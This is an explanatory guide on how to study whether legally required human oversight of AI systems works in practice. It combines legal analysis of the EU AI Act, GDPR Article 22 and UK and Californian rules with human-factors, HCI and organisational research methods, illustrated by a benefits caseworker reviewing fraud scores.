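# How to study whether legally required human oversight of AI works: combining legal analysis with human factors and organisational research

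## What the law requires of human overseers, and why legal analysis needs other methods

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means monitoring an AI system and intervening in its operation or output to reduce risk. Several laws now require it. The best known is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which requires organisations that use certain AI systems to assign people to oversee them. Lawyers can work out what this duty means, but researchers from other fields have methods for finding out whether the assigned people carry it out, or could.

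In a municipal benefits office, for example, a computer system might score each application for the risk of fraud or error, and a caseworker who sees the score then decides whether to pay, refuse or investigate. The caseworker is the human overseer. A lawyer can learn from the statute that her employer must choose someone with the right training, that she must have the authority to set the score aside, and that the company that built the system must have made it possible for her to understand it. But the lawyer cannot learn from the statute how long she has for each file, whether she notices when a score is wrong, how often she departs from the score, or how her manager reacts when she does. Even two offices with identical training certificates and written procedures could differ in whether their caseworkers correct the system's mistakes or accept every score.

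### The duties in Articles 14 and 26

The AI Act divides responsibility for her working conditions between two organisations. The provider develops the AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer, here the benefits office, uses the system in its work. Article 14 deals mainly with the provider's duties and Article 26 with the deployer's. Both articles apply only to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as decisions on eligibility for public benefits, and AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

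Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*, a text consolidated to 27 July 2026. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both, and the measures must be in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The system must also reach the deployer in a form that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

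- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it so as to detect anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure.

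On this wording, the provider must make certain conduct possible, but neither article places a duty on the caseworker herself. A system could enable her to override a score, yet she might never do so. The provider must also enable her to "remain aware" of automation bias, but a person can be well aware of a bias and still give way to it.

One part of Article 14 is easier to check. When a deployer uses AI to identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it, subject to exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. An inspector can count how many people verified an identification, but cannot use a count to check whether overseers "properly understand" a system or "duly monitor" it. The Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its purposes,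 help only a little. Recital 73, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, calls for mechanisms that guide and inform the overseer about whether, when and how to intervene.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It sets no minimum training hours or maximum caseload, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. Deployers must also monitor the system in line with the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that it presents a risk of the kind the Act defines, they must suspend its use and notify the provider and the authorities. They must keep the system's automatic logs, as far as they control them, for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. This duty matters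 for research because the logs may be the only record of what an overseer did on an ordinary day.

Since July 2026, Article 4 of the Act has required providers and deployers to take measures that support their staff's AI literacy, meaning the knowledge staff need to use AI sensibly. The article states that they need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. Yet ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 91 Definition of special responsibilities and obligations for deployers* treats "an adequate level of AI literacy" as part of the competence that an overseer must have. A lawyer can argue from these texts about how low the caseworker's literacy can be before her employer breaches Article 26, but someone still has to find out what she knows.

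### When the duties apply

The two articles do not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026 that amends the AI Act, postpones their application to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. According to its recitals, the reasons are delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national bodies and procedures for assessing compliance.

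A system that is on the market or in service before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. If the caseworker's office introduced its scoring system in 2025 and does not significantly change the design, it has until that date to comply, almost four years from autumn 2026.

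The duties may also change before they apply. Under the published regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where equivalent rules in product-safety law may apply instead of Article 14 and neighbouring requirements. The Commission is also to issue guidelines on both Article 14 and Article 26.

Nobody can therefore observe compliance with these duties yet. An office that assigned an untrained overseer in October 2026 would not yet breach Article 26, and a survey of such offices would at most measure their preparation. Researchers have to study older legal duties, pilot projects and simulations instead.

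The most important of the older duties is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which has applied since May 2018. It gives people a right, with broad exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. Koulu (2020), in *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, describes this provision as having set the stage for human oversight of algorithms. She reports that official guidelines warn organisations that they cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The person must have the authority and competence to change the result. The parallel with the caseworker is close, but the incentives differ. Under the GDPR, an organisation can avoid the restriction by showing that a human took a real part in the decision, whereas under the AI Act the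 duty of oversight applies however much the human does. Evidence of token involvement under the GDPR therefore points to a risk under the AI Act but does not directly predict what will happen there. Pilots are also limited because organisations that volunteer for them may be unusually well prepared. A simulation lets researchers control the system's errors exactly but leaves out most of the office environment.

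### Four ways of asking about the overseer

Legal scholars ordinarily do doctrinal analysis, which means working out what the law requires from statutes, court rulings and accepted methods of interpretation. They look for a reasoned interpretation that fits the law's text and purpose and that a court could adopt. For example, in a talk summarised by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg points out that the AI Act's concept of oversight is narrower than the everyday one. It covers monitoring and intervention while a system is in use, so it excludes, for instance, a human review that begins only when an affected person contests a decision. She also asks how to read the exception for systems that perform only a "preparatory task". That question determines whether the oversight duties apply to a given system at all, and no experiment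 could settle it.

Human factors is the study of how people perform with machines and how to design tasks and equipment for them. Its practitioners would ask whether a person with this caseload and screen can detect a wrong score, and what makes her miss one. To answer, they would measure the share of errors she catches, the time she takes, and how both change when the workload rises. Training records would not persuade them, because a trained person can still fail at a task that no one could do well for eight hours.

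The idea of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, also comes from this field. It grew out of research on industrial process control and aviation, where machines took over routine work decades ago and left people to supervise. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating the easy parts of an operator's job can make the remaining parts harder. The operator must monitor through long uneventful periods, then take over when the situation is most difficult. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka named automation bias in work on pilots and automated cockpit aids. They distinguished errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, from errors of commission, in which a person follows a machine's wrong advice. The caseworker can make the first by paying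 a fraudulent claim with a low score, and the second by refusing an honest claim with a high score. A study that looks only at flagged files will miss her errors of omission.

Human-computer interaction (HCI), the study and design of how people use computer systems, overlaps with human factors, but its researchers focus more on building and comparing interfaces. They test alternative designs with users and record what the users notice, understand and do. For example, they can examine whether the caseworker decides differently if the score appears after she has read the file, and whether an explanation beside the score helps her find mistakes or makes a wrong score more convincing. Their results are most directly relevant to the provider, whose duty under Article 14 expressly includes "appropriate human-machine interface tools".

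Organisational research examines how rules, incentives, hierarchy and routine shape what people do at work. Researchers study the office as a whole, using observation, interviews and documents to describe how people actually work and explain why. Koulu draws on an early example, Kenneth Laudon's 1974 study of computers in American public administration. Laudon found that when a central authority outside the organisation set the objectives, computerisation tended to serve cost savings, central control and surveillance of employees. When the organisation set its own objectives, it tended to concentrate on the quality of its internal processes. For the caseworker, this means that "authority" under Article 26 involves both formal permission and working conditions that let her use it. Her job description may permit her to override the score while her daily target discourages her from doing so.

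### How the combination arose

Before the AI Act existed, Koulu, a legal scholar at the University of Helsinki, examined the European Commission's 2019 and 2020 policy papers in light of research in HCI, organisation studies and science and technology studies. She argued that the papers relied on human oversight as a central safeguard but did not specify what has to happen between the system and the overseer for oversight to provide protection. Research on operators gave reasons to doubt that it would, including boredom with routine monitoring, automation bias and alert fatigue, in which too many warnings dull attention.

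Koulu's explanation of why lawmakers still favour oversight is perhaps the most useful part of her analysis for anyone designing a study. Oversight fits the way institutions already make decisions, it is fairly easy to write into a technical specification, and digital traces readily confirm that somebody pressed the button or ticked the box, though not that the person protected anyone. She warned that oversight could become "an empty procedural shell" that justifies automation without protecting fundamental rights. Organisational researchers use a related term, symbolic compliance, for adopting the visible form of a legal duty without changing how the work is done.

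Koulu collected no new data, and the research on operators that she cites is mostly about technical systems very different from a benefits office. Her article gives good reason to test whether caseworkers can oversee AI, but it does not establish that they cannot. She also cautions against idealising the past, since officials followed internal guidelines and made routine decisions long before algorithms arrived. A fair study of the caseworker would therefore compare her with how she and her colleagues worked before they had the score, not with an ideal official who weighs every file afresh.

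In the summer of 2025, a larger group of specialists in AI, HCI, human factors, psychology, philosophy and law met for a week at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science research seminars, to found what the organisers called a "science of human oversight". Langer and colleagues report that the participants defined oversight by its purpose, which is to reduce risk sufficiently. The participants held that its effectiveness depends on the overseer's access to relevant information, power to affect the outcome, self-control and intentions. Legal scholars still dispute what "effective" means in the Act. To evaluate oversight, the participants proposed using both quantitative and qualitative methods to measure whether overseers detect and override erroneous outputs, whether they follow oversight protocols, and how performance develops over the long term.

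Two participants, Tim Miller and Liz Sonenberg, argued that many supposedly new problems of AI oversight are familiar from decades of research on imperfect automation. If they are right, legal scholars can draw on many existing findings, though they have to check how far results from cockpits and control rooms apply to people who read case files. The seminar's main product was a framework, which the organisers presented as a foundation for future empirical work. The organisers' list of disciplines does not include organisational research, although they count time, resources and clear roles among the conditions of good oversight.

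Several kinds of evidence can help researchers study the caseworker's oversight. Experimenters can give people like her a set of files with seeded errors (known mistakes placed among the AI outputs) and see which ones they catch. Logs from deployed systems show the override rate, the share of outputs that overseers change or reject, but not whether the changes were right. Interviews and observation can reveal why she does or does not override an output. Court cases and accident investigations reconstruct particular failures in detail, often using documents that outside researchers could not obtain. Compliance tests turn the legal requirement into a procedure that an assessor can run. Standards bodies were still drafting guidance for these tests when *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) appeared.

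## Legal analysis: turning a duty into something that can be observed

Suppose a researcher finds that the caseworker at the benefits office set aside 3 of the last 100 fraud scores. Whether that number counts against her employer depends on the duty. If the law requires only that she could have set any score aside, the number hardly matters. If the law requires her to take a real part in each decision, the researcher needs to know what she did with the other 97. If the law requires her to reduce risk, someone has to find out how many of the 100 scores were wrong.

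The empirical study begins with doctrinal analysis, which establishes who owes the duty, what conduct or result it concerns, and what would count as a breach. The researcher then specifies what she will observe as a measure of the legal concept, a step social scientists call operationalisation. The measure has construct validity to the degree that it captures that concept. A certificate of attendance, for example, is easy to collect but is a poor measure of "competence" if everyone who sat through the course received one.

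The courts decide what the words of Article 14 mean. Researchers who study it therefore cannot choose their own definitions and revise them when they fit the data badly, as psychologists can with a concept such as workload. A measure of a legal concept needs a legal argument for its validity as well as a statistical one.

### From "solely" to "meaningful"

Lawmakers have used a few phrases to describe the human role in automated decisions. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) collected 41 documents from around the world: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of policy guidance, and ten documents about American risk assessments in criminal justice and child welfare. He identified the central principle of each document and found three approaches.

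Twenty documents, all laws or bills and many modelled on the GDPR, restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means. Fourteen stressed human discretion. Canada's directive on automated decisions, for instance, requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency's decision is likely to have a high impact. Ten of these were the documents about American risk assessments. In them, developers, agencies and courts answered critics by pointing out that staff and judges could override the algorithm. The remaining seven required human involvement to be "meaningful", to rule out rubber-stamping.

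None of the seven defined "meaningful" precisely, but Green drew three components from them. The person must have the competence and authority to disagree with the algorithm, must understand how it works, and must weigh all the relevant information without depending on the algorithm's advice. Green doubted that these components would protect anyone, because he read the evidence as showing that people either cannot achieve them or do not decide better when they do. He found his documents through searches, news stories and academic literature, so his counts show which approaches existed but not how common each was worldwide.

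His survey predates the final AI Act and used the European Commission's 2021 proposal. Since then, the EU has made effective oversight a binding requirement, its highest court has interpreted the GDPR's restriction, the United Kingdom has written "meaningful" into the definition of a solely automated decision, and California has listed what a human reviewer must do. These four tests require different evidence.

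### Four legal tests

Article 14 of the AI Act aims to reduce risk, so whether a system can be "effectively overseen" depends on whether oversight reduces risk or is capable of doing so. The Act does not state how large the reduction must be. Providers who follow the future technical standards will be presumed to comply, but Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that in a dispute the courts will still have to examine whether the particular measures made oversight effective.

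The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted the phrase **"based solely on automated processing"** in Article 22 GDPR in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions about contracts. On that view, anyone checking whether the decision was automated would have to study the lender's staff.

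In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that when a credit agency automatically calculates the probability that a person will meet payment commitments, the calculation is itself "automated individual decision-making" if a third party "draws strongly" on the result to establish, implement or terminate a contract with that person. The court therefore placed the decision at the calculation, before the third party acts on it. It reached this result by the usual method of interpreting EU law, which considers a provision's wording, context and purpose.

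Article 22 applies only when three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include a score. They spent little time on "solely" because the parties agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The lender's strong reliance on the score mattered to the third condition. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

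According to a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), the score counted as a decision because of this factual finding. Researchers could therefore measure the share of low scores that end in refusal. But the ruling sets no threshold, so finding refusals in 70 per cent of such cases would not settle whether the bank drew "strongly" on the score. The share also would not show whether bank staff followed the score or examined each application and came to agree with it.

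The ruling also leaves open how much a person must do before a decision stops being solely automated. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, take it to mean that a decision can count as automated when the score was decisive, even if the person responsible had real power to decide otherwise. They conclude that an organisation could fulfil its oversight duties under the AI Act and still make automated decisions under Article 22. Their reading is persuasive where one organisation supplies a score to another, but less certain where a benefits office both produces the score and decides the claim. The judges were partly concerned with a gap in protection that arises when three parties are involved, because the agency would not owe the applicant an explanation and the lender would not have one to give. That gap is smaller when a single office holds both the score and the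 file.

Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, replaces Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR. It keeps the word "solely" but gives it a new definition. A decision now rests solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision came about through profiling. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers may make regulations stating whether particular kinds of case qualify.

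The same section contains a different test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence" them. An inspector could look for such an opportunity in the software and the written procedure, and an override button would count even if nobody had ever pressed it. An unused button would not be evidence of involvement, which requires showing what somebody did.

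LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions, explains that human review has two roles in UK data protection law. It helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and it can also be a legal requirement in itself. For example, a person who has received a significant, solely automated decision must be able to obtain human intervention afterwards. A study should examine these roles separately because a caseworker deciding an ordinary claim and a colleague reconsidering a disputed one work on different files, at different speeds and with different information.

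The California Privacy Protection Agency announced in *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) that businesses using automated decision-making technology for significant decisions must comply with new rules from 1 January 2027. In its replies to public comments, the agency confirmed that the rules cover technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace or substantially replace human decision-making. According to the National Law Review, a business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement.

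Section 7001(e) of the regulations sets three requirements for that involvement: the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, must analyse it along with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. Green found similar components scattered through policy guidance. Of the four tests, this one is the easiest to turn into observations, because each requirement concerns something that a reviewer knows, does or is allowed to do. However, none of them requires the reviewer to be right, so a reviewer who meets all three but regularly reaches the wrong answer still counts as involved.

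The differences matter in an ordinary case. Suppose the caseworker understands the score, has authority to set it aside, opens each file for forty seconds and nearly always follows the score. She has an opportunity to influence the decision, which would satisfy the test for the intelligence services. Under the general UK test, a lawyer could argue either way about whether forty seconds is enough. If she worked for a Californian business, the dispute would be over whether she could analyse the other relevant information in that time. If an outside agency supplied the score and low scores almost always led to refusal, SCHUFA suggests that the score could itself be the decision, however carefully she read the file. Under the AI Act, the central question would be whether her review reduces the risk of a wrongful refusal or payment.

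### What the human is there to achieve

A person in an automated process may have a purpose other than catching errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price distinguish nine roles. A human may:

- correct the system's errors, its biases or its poor fit with a particular situation;
- make the process resilient by taking over or stopping it in an emergency;
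- justify decisions by giving reasons for them;
- protect the dignity of the people affected;
- be accountable, so that somebody bears liability or blame;
- stand in for human values, or serve as proof that the organisation has done something;
- add friction by slowing the process down;
- be a "warm body" whose presence preserves a human job;
- act as an interface between the system and the people who use it.

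A caseworker who has never caught a wrong score may still protect applicants' dignity by hearing each person's account and explaining each refusal in terms they can challenge. An experimenter who counted only corrected errors would record this as a failure. To measure these benefits, a researcher would ask applicants whether they could put their case, and would compare the written reasons with what the applicants had said.

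Whether such service satisfies the law depends on the provision. The stated aim of Article 14 of the AI Act is to reduce risk, so a courteous hearing does not by itself make oversight effective. A lawyer could still argue that it reduces a risk to fundamental rights, since the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects human dignity. The case is stronger under Article 22 GDPR. Where that article permits an automated decision based on a contract or the person's consent, it guarantees at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express a view and to contest the result.

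Accountability needs more care because, as Green warns, oversight policies let vendors and agencies shift responsibility for an algorithm's harms onto frontline staff. Sterz and colleagues offer a way to separate real accountability from misplaced blame. They hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if she could affect it, knew enough about her situation and was in control of her own actions. If a caseworker signs a decision without time to read the file, her name is on the letter, but it may not be fair to hold her responsible for the result. Sterz and colleagues caution that legal responsibility varies between areas of law and may not match moral responsibility.

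### Conditions of effective oversight

If oversight is meant to reduce risk, a researcher must know what an overseer needs to reduce it. Sterz and colleagues, who come from computer science, philosophy, psychology and law, propose that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. The Dagstuhl participants later named the same four.

The caseworker needs causal power, meaning the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. If she can override a score on her screen but the payment system restores it overnight, she has only a "pseudo-option" and lacks causal power. She also needs epistemic access, which is sufficient but not necessarily perfect knowledge of her decision situation. This covers what the system is doing, what could go wrong, what she can do about it and what would happen if she did it.

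The other two conditions concern the overseer herself. Self-control means she can decide on any course of action open to her and carry it through. Exhaustion can remove it, as can a job too dull for a normal person to concentrate on. Fitting intentions mean she wants to reduce risk while giving proper weight to other interests. An overseer who no longer cares, or who wants to harm a particular group, is ineffective even with perfect information and a working override.

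Most of Article 14(4) corresponds to these conditions. The overseer's ability to disregard an output or stop the system concerns causal power and self-control, while the ability to understand the system and interpret its output concerns epistemic access. Fitting intentions have almost no counterpart in the text, which regulates the conduct of organisations rather than the motives of overseers. A study that examines only the listed abilities could therefore miss the problem in an office where all the overseers know how to override a score but none of them want to.

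The same factor can also both help and hinder an overseer. Accountability may make her more attentive, but Sterz and colleagues point out that if she must report every override and fears she cannot justify it, she may let a doubtful output stand. They present their list of factors as examples and acknowledge that it needs considerable empirical research. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much of it a given setting requires, so their work gives researchers four things to examine but no threshold for effective oversight.

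*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) develops these conditions in the framework that grew out of the Dagstuhl seminar. It defines effectiveness as how far oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A caseworker could meet all four conditions and prevent almost no harm because the scores in her office are nearly always right. She would be effective under the earlier definition, but a study measuring harm reduction would find little effect. A lawyer would have to decide which finding matters under Article 14, whose wording requires a system that people *can* effectively oversee.

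Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three levels of effectiveness, each more demanding than the last. In handover, a person takes over when the AI system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, she identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, she rejects bad outputs and relies on good ones well enough that she and the system together perform better than either alone. The caseworker might succeed at handover, because she handles unscored files well, but fail at error detection, because she misses most of the wrong scores. Article 14 does not clearly require synergy, so a finding that the caseworker and the system together perform no better than the system alone does not by itself establish a breach.

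For anyone planning fieldwork or an experiment, the most useful part of the framework may be its breakdown of monitoring and intervention. It identifies five points at which oversight can fail, and each would show up differently in the benefits office:

- The relevant information is unavailable, because the payslip that contradicts the score sits in a database the caseworker cannot open.
- She does not detect it, because it appears on the fourth tab of a crowded screen.
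- She misinterprets it, taking a real discrepancy for a clerical slip.
- She lacks the capability to act, because she has no permission, skill or willingness to override the score.
- Intervention is not feasible, because an override takes twenty minutes and she has fifteen files left to finish.

In each case, the office's records would show that the caseworker accepted a wrong score. A researcher would need further evidence to tell which failure occurred, and each failure has a different remedy.

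The framework also covers oversight by people other than the caseworker. She carries out real-time oversight of single outputs, developers or managers carry out systemic oversight by looking at many outputs together, and compliance officers enforce legal and contractual obligations. A pattern of harsher scores for one group may be visible only across a month of data. Researchers who tested only the caseworker would then blame her for missing something she had no means of seeing.

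Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template for documenting oversight and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, writing down the roles revealed a possible gap in responsibility between two designated overseers. The exercise supports the template as a tool for planning and analysis, but it did not measure whether overseers working under such a plan catch more errors.

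### Working through one provision: "aware" of automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14(4)(b), the provision on remaining "aware" of automation bias, is the first in EU law to name a cognitive bias. They found little in the legislative history to explain why it was included. An opinion of the European Parliament had mentioned experiments on automation bias, but the final recitals do not. Researchers therefore have no established legal test of awareness to use, and at least three measures are consistent with the provision's wording.

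One way to read "aware" is as knowledge of the bias, which is close to the word's ordinary meaning. To test this, the researcher asks the caseworker to explain automation bias, recognise an example and say when it is most likely. Because the Act says "remain", the researcher should ask months after the training rather than at the end of it. A knowledge test is inexpensive and easy to repeat, but it favours a minimal response by providers, because an overseer who remembers being told that the bias exists would pass. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a simple notification requirement and tell overseers only that.

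Another measure is self-reported vigilance. At intervals during the day, the caseworker rates how carefully she checked the last few scores. This comes closer to "remain", since it concerns her state of mind while she works. But people can misjudge their own attention, or report what they think their employer wants to hear. The questions may also remind her to be careful, which would change the vigilance they are meant to measure.

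The last measure is actual reliance on wrong outputs. The researcher plants errors among the caseworker's files and records how often she follows them. This comes closest to the purpose of Article 14, because a caseworker's ability to define automation bias does not help an applicant who is wrongly refused. It fits the wording less well, since a person can be aware of a bias and still give way to it.

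Measures of knowledge, vigilance and reliance can give different results for the same person. Suppose three caseworkers each receive 100 files, 20 of them with a wrong score. The first explains automation bias perfectly and reports that she checked every score with care, but she follows 14 of the 20 wrong scores. The second has never heard of the term and rates her vigilance as poor, but she follows only two because she habitually reads the file before looking at the score. The first would pass a test of knowledge or vigilance but fail one of reliance, and the second would do the reverse. The third distrusts the system and follows none of the wrong scores, but she also rejects 40 of the 80 correct ones. She would pass the reliance test despite making many decisions worse. Laux and Ruschemeier warn of such overcorrection, which can violate the rights of the people concerned just as over-reliance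 can.

Even the figure of 14 out of 20 is not yet a measure of reliance, since some of those files may be so difficult that the caseworker would have decided them wrongly without any score. The researcher needs a comparison group of similar caseworkers who decide the same 20 files and see no score. If they get five wrong on average, the estimated effect of the wrong scores is

14/20 − 5/20 = 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45,

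or 45 percentage points. The raw figure would have overstated it by more than half.

The measure with the best construct validity depends on how one reads the provision. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that providers must do more than make information available. Because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, they argue, someone must assess whether the awareness measures worked, and biased decisions could be evidence that they did not. On this reading, actual reliance is the most important measure. But lawmakers wrote "aware" when they could have required providers to reduce the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier themselves call the wording weak and suggest that it may reflect scientific uncertainty about causes and remedies. On the narrower reading, which requires only awareness, a lasting understanding of the bias would be enough.

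Until a court chooses between these readings, it is prudent to collect all three measures and report them separately. Combining them into a single "awareness score" would hide the cases that matter most for the legal argument. If caseworkers understand the bias and still follow wrong scores, information alone has not been enough. If they neither understand it nor resist it, the provider's instructions or the office's training may have failed to explain it. To find out whether an on-screen warning "enables" awareness, a researcher also has to compare caseworkers who see the warning with others who do not.

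To measure reliance, someone must also know which outputs are wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier show how hard this can be with an example from hiring. A provider declares its system fair if the selection rate for a minority group is at least 80 per cent of the highest rate for any group. The system selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the output fails the provider's test, although selecting one more woman would have made the numbers equal. An overseer might reasonably judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on statistical thresholds. An experimenter who marked the overseer as biased for accepting the output would be applying the provider's definition of fairness, which may differ from the law's.

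A high fraud score indicates a probability, so one honest claimant with a high score does not prove the score wrong. When seeding errors to test overseers, the researcher should therefore choose mistakes that anyone applying the rules would recognise, such as a score calculated from another person's income. The results will then provide less evidence about the disputed cases in which an overseer's judgement may matter most.

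### A duty on providers, causes among deployers

Even a well-designed study that finds strong reliance on wrong scores does not show who broke the law. Article 14(4)(b) places the duty to enable awareness of automation bias on the provider, but Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the bias occurs at the deployer's workplace, where many of its causes also lie. The provider controls the interface, the way it presents information and the instructions, while the deployer controls workload, training, the working environment and how far staff must answer for their decisions. The bias also depends on how tired and how conscientious the overseer is, which the provider cannot control.

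To narrow this gap, Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26, read together with Article 14, plausibly obliges deployers to enable awareness of automation bias as far as they control its causes. They describe this reading as "at least possible", and a deployer could reply that lawmakers mentioned automation bias only in the article on providers. Some useful measures would also require a broad reading of "awareness", since a lighter caseload, for example, can reduce over-reliance without teaching anyone about it.

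Because the provider and the deployer have different duties, a researcher should test two versions of the interface, each under a light and a heavy caseload. Testing one system in one office cannot separate the provider's contribution from the deployer's. If reliance on wrong scores falls with the better interface at both caseloads, the evidence points towards the provider's design. If it falls only when caseworkers have more time, whichever interface they use, the evidence points towards the deployer. If the better interface helps only under a light caseload, both contributed, and a lawyer has to argue how to divide responsibility between them.

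Automation bias is harder to prove in an individual case. Laux and Ruschemeier observe that a single decision will rarely show its influence, because establishing a psychological bias usually takes many observations. They expect courts to rely on experts who review the conditions of oversight, including the information overseers received and the time stamps on their decisions. Researchers who measure both these conditions and overseers' reliance on the AI would help experts judge which conditions predict error.

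The table sets out how the main legal phrases could lead to observations. Each sign rests on an interpretation that a court could reject.

| Legal phrase | Observable sign | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| "Effectively overseen" (AI Act, Article 14) | Fewer or less serious harms with the overseer than without her | Controlled experiment; comparison of outcomes |
| "Remain aware" of automation bias (AI Act, Article 14) | Lasting knowledge of the bias; few additional errors when the output is wrong | Delayed knowledge test; seeded errors with a comparison group |
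| "Competence, training and authority" (AI Act, Article 26) | Correct handling of test files; overrides that take effect and bring no penalty | Practical test; interviews and observation |
| "Based solely on automated processing" (GDPR, Article 22, after SCHUFA) | Share of adverse scores that end in an adverse decision | Analysis of decision records |
| "Meaningful human involvement" (UK) | Information consulted, time spent, and reasons that go beyond the score | Usage logs; file review; observation |
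| "Human involvement" (California) | Ability to interpret the output; use of other relevant information; power to change the decision | Practical test; usage logs; review of procedures |

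## Controlled experiments with overseers

To estimate what would have happened to a benefits claim if nobody had overseen the score, experimenters can give the same files to several groups of caseworkers and change one condition at a time. A benefits office cannot observe this itself, because each claim receives only one decision.

The researcher plants errors among files that have a clear correct decision, perhaps copies of closed cases with the names changed. She then randomly assigns caseworkers to groups. If the groups are large enough, one is unlikely to be much more experienced or sceptical than another, so a large difference in their decisions probably comes from the condition she varied between them.

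The comparison determines which legal question the experiment can help answer. Comparing caseworkers who see the scores with caseworkers who decide alone shows how the scores change people's decisions. To find out whether oversight reduces risk, as Article 14 intends, the researcher also needs the results of the system alone, with every score followed automatically. Suppose the system alone makes 100 errors in 1,000 files, the system with an overseer makes 130, and caseworkers without a system make 300. The office makes fewer errors than it did before it bought the system, but the oversight adds 30. The same design can compare one form of oversight with another, such as one reviewer with two.

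A short test gives only a rough estimate of how often one person catches errors. If a caseworker catches 12 of 20 wrong scores, her long-run rate could plausibly be between about 36 and 81 per cent. Experimenters therefore usually compare averages across many people. These averages are useful for evaluating an interface or a caseload, but much less useful for judging whether a particular caseworker is competent.

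### What experimenters measure

The most direct measure is the share of wrong outputs that overseers detect. A careful experimenter records separately whether an overseer noticed a problem and whether they changed the decision, because failing to notice and failing to act have different remedies.

Reliance is the extent to which people follow the system's output. In one common procedure, the caseworker first decides alone, then sees the score and may revise her decision. The share of decisions she changes towards the score measures its influence on her. However, deciding first may make her more independent than she would be in an office where the score is on the screen when she opens the file.

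Researchers usually measure workload by self-report. In the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire from the 1980s, people rate a task's mental and physical demands, its time pressure, their effort and frustration, and how well they think they performed. Experimenters can also add a second task, such as responding to a tone, and treat slower responses as a sign that the main task is taking up more of the person's attention. If detection falls sharply when the caseload doubles, the result is relevant to whether the office gave its overseers the "necessary support" that Article 26 requires.

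Situation awareness, a concept from aviation research, means perceiving the relevant facts, understanding them and anticipating what will happen next. The psychologist Mica Endsley developed a way to test it in which the experimenter pauses a simulation, hides the screen and asks questions. Partway through a file, the experimenter might ask a caseworker what income the score is based on, whether any document contradicts that figure, and what will happen to the claimant if the caseworker accepts the score. Wrong answers can reveal a weakness even when the caseworker makes the right decision by luck. But the interruptions may make the caseworker more attentive than usual.

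### Telling good outputs from bad ones

An overseer who reverses every output will catch every error, so a high detection rate alone does not show that oversight is good. To address this, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory. The theory applies to any judgement made on imperfect evidence, such as whether a medical test indicates disease or whether a defendant is guilty (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). It separates sensitivity from response bias, which together determine how often a person is right. In oversight, sensitivity is the overseer's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones. Response bias is her tendency to favour reversing outputs or letting them stand.

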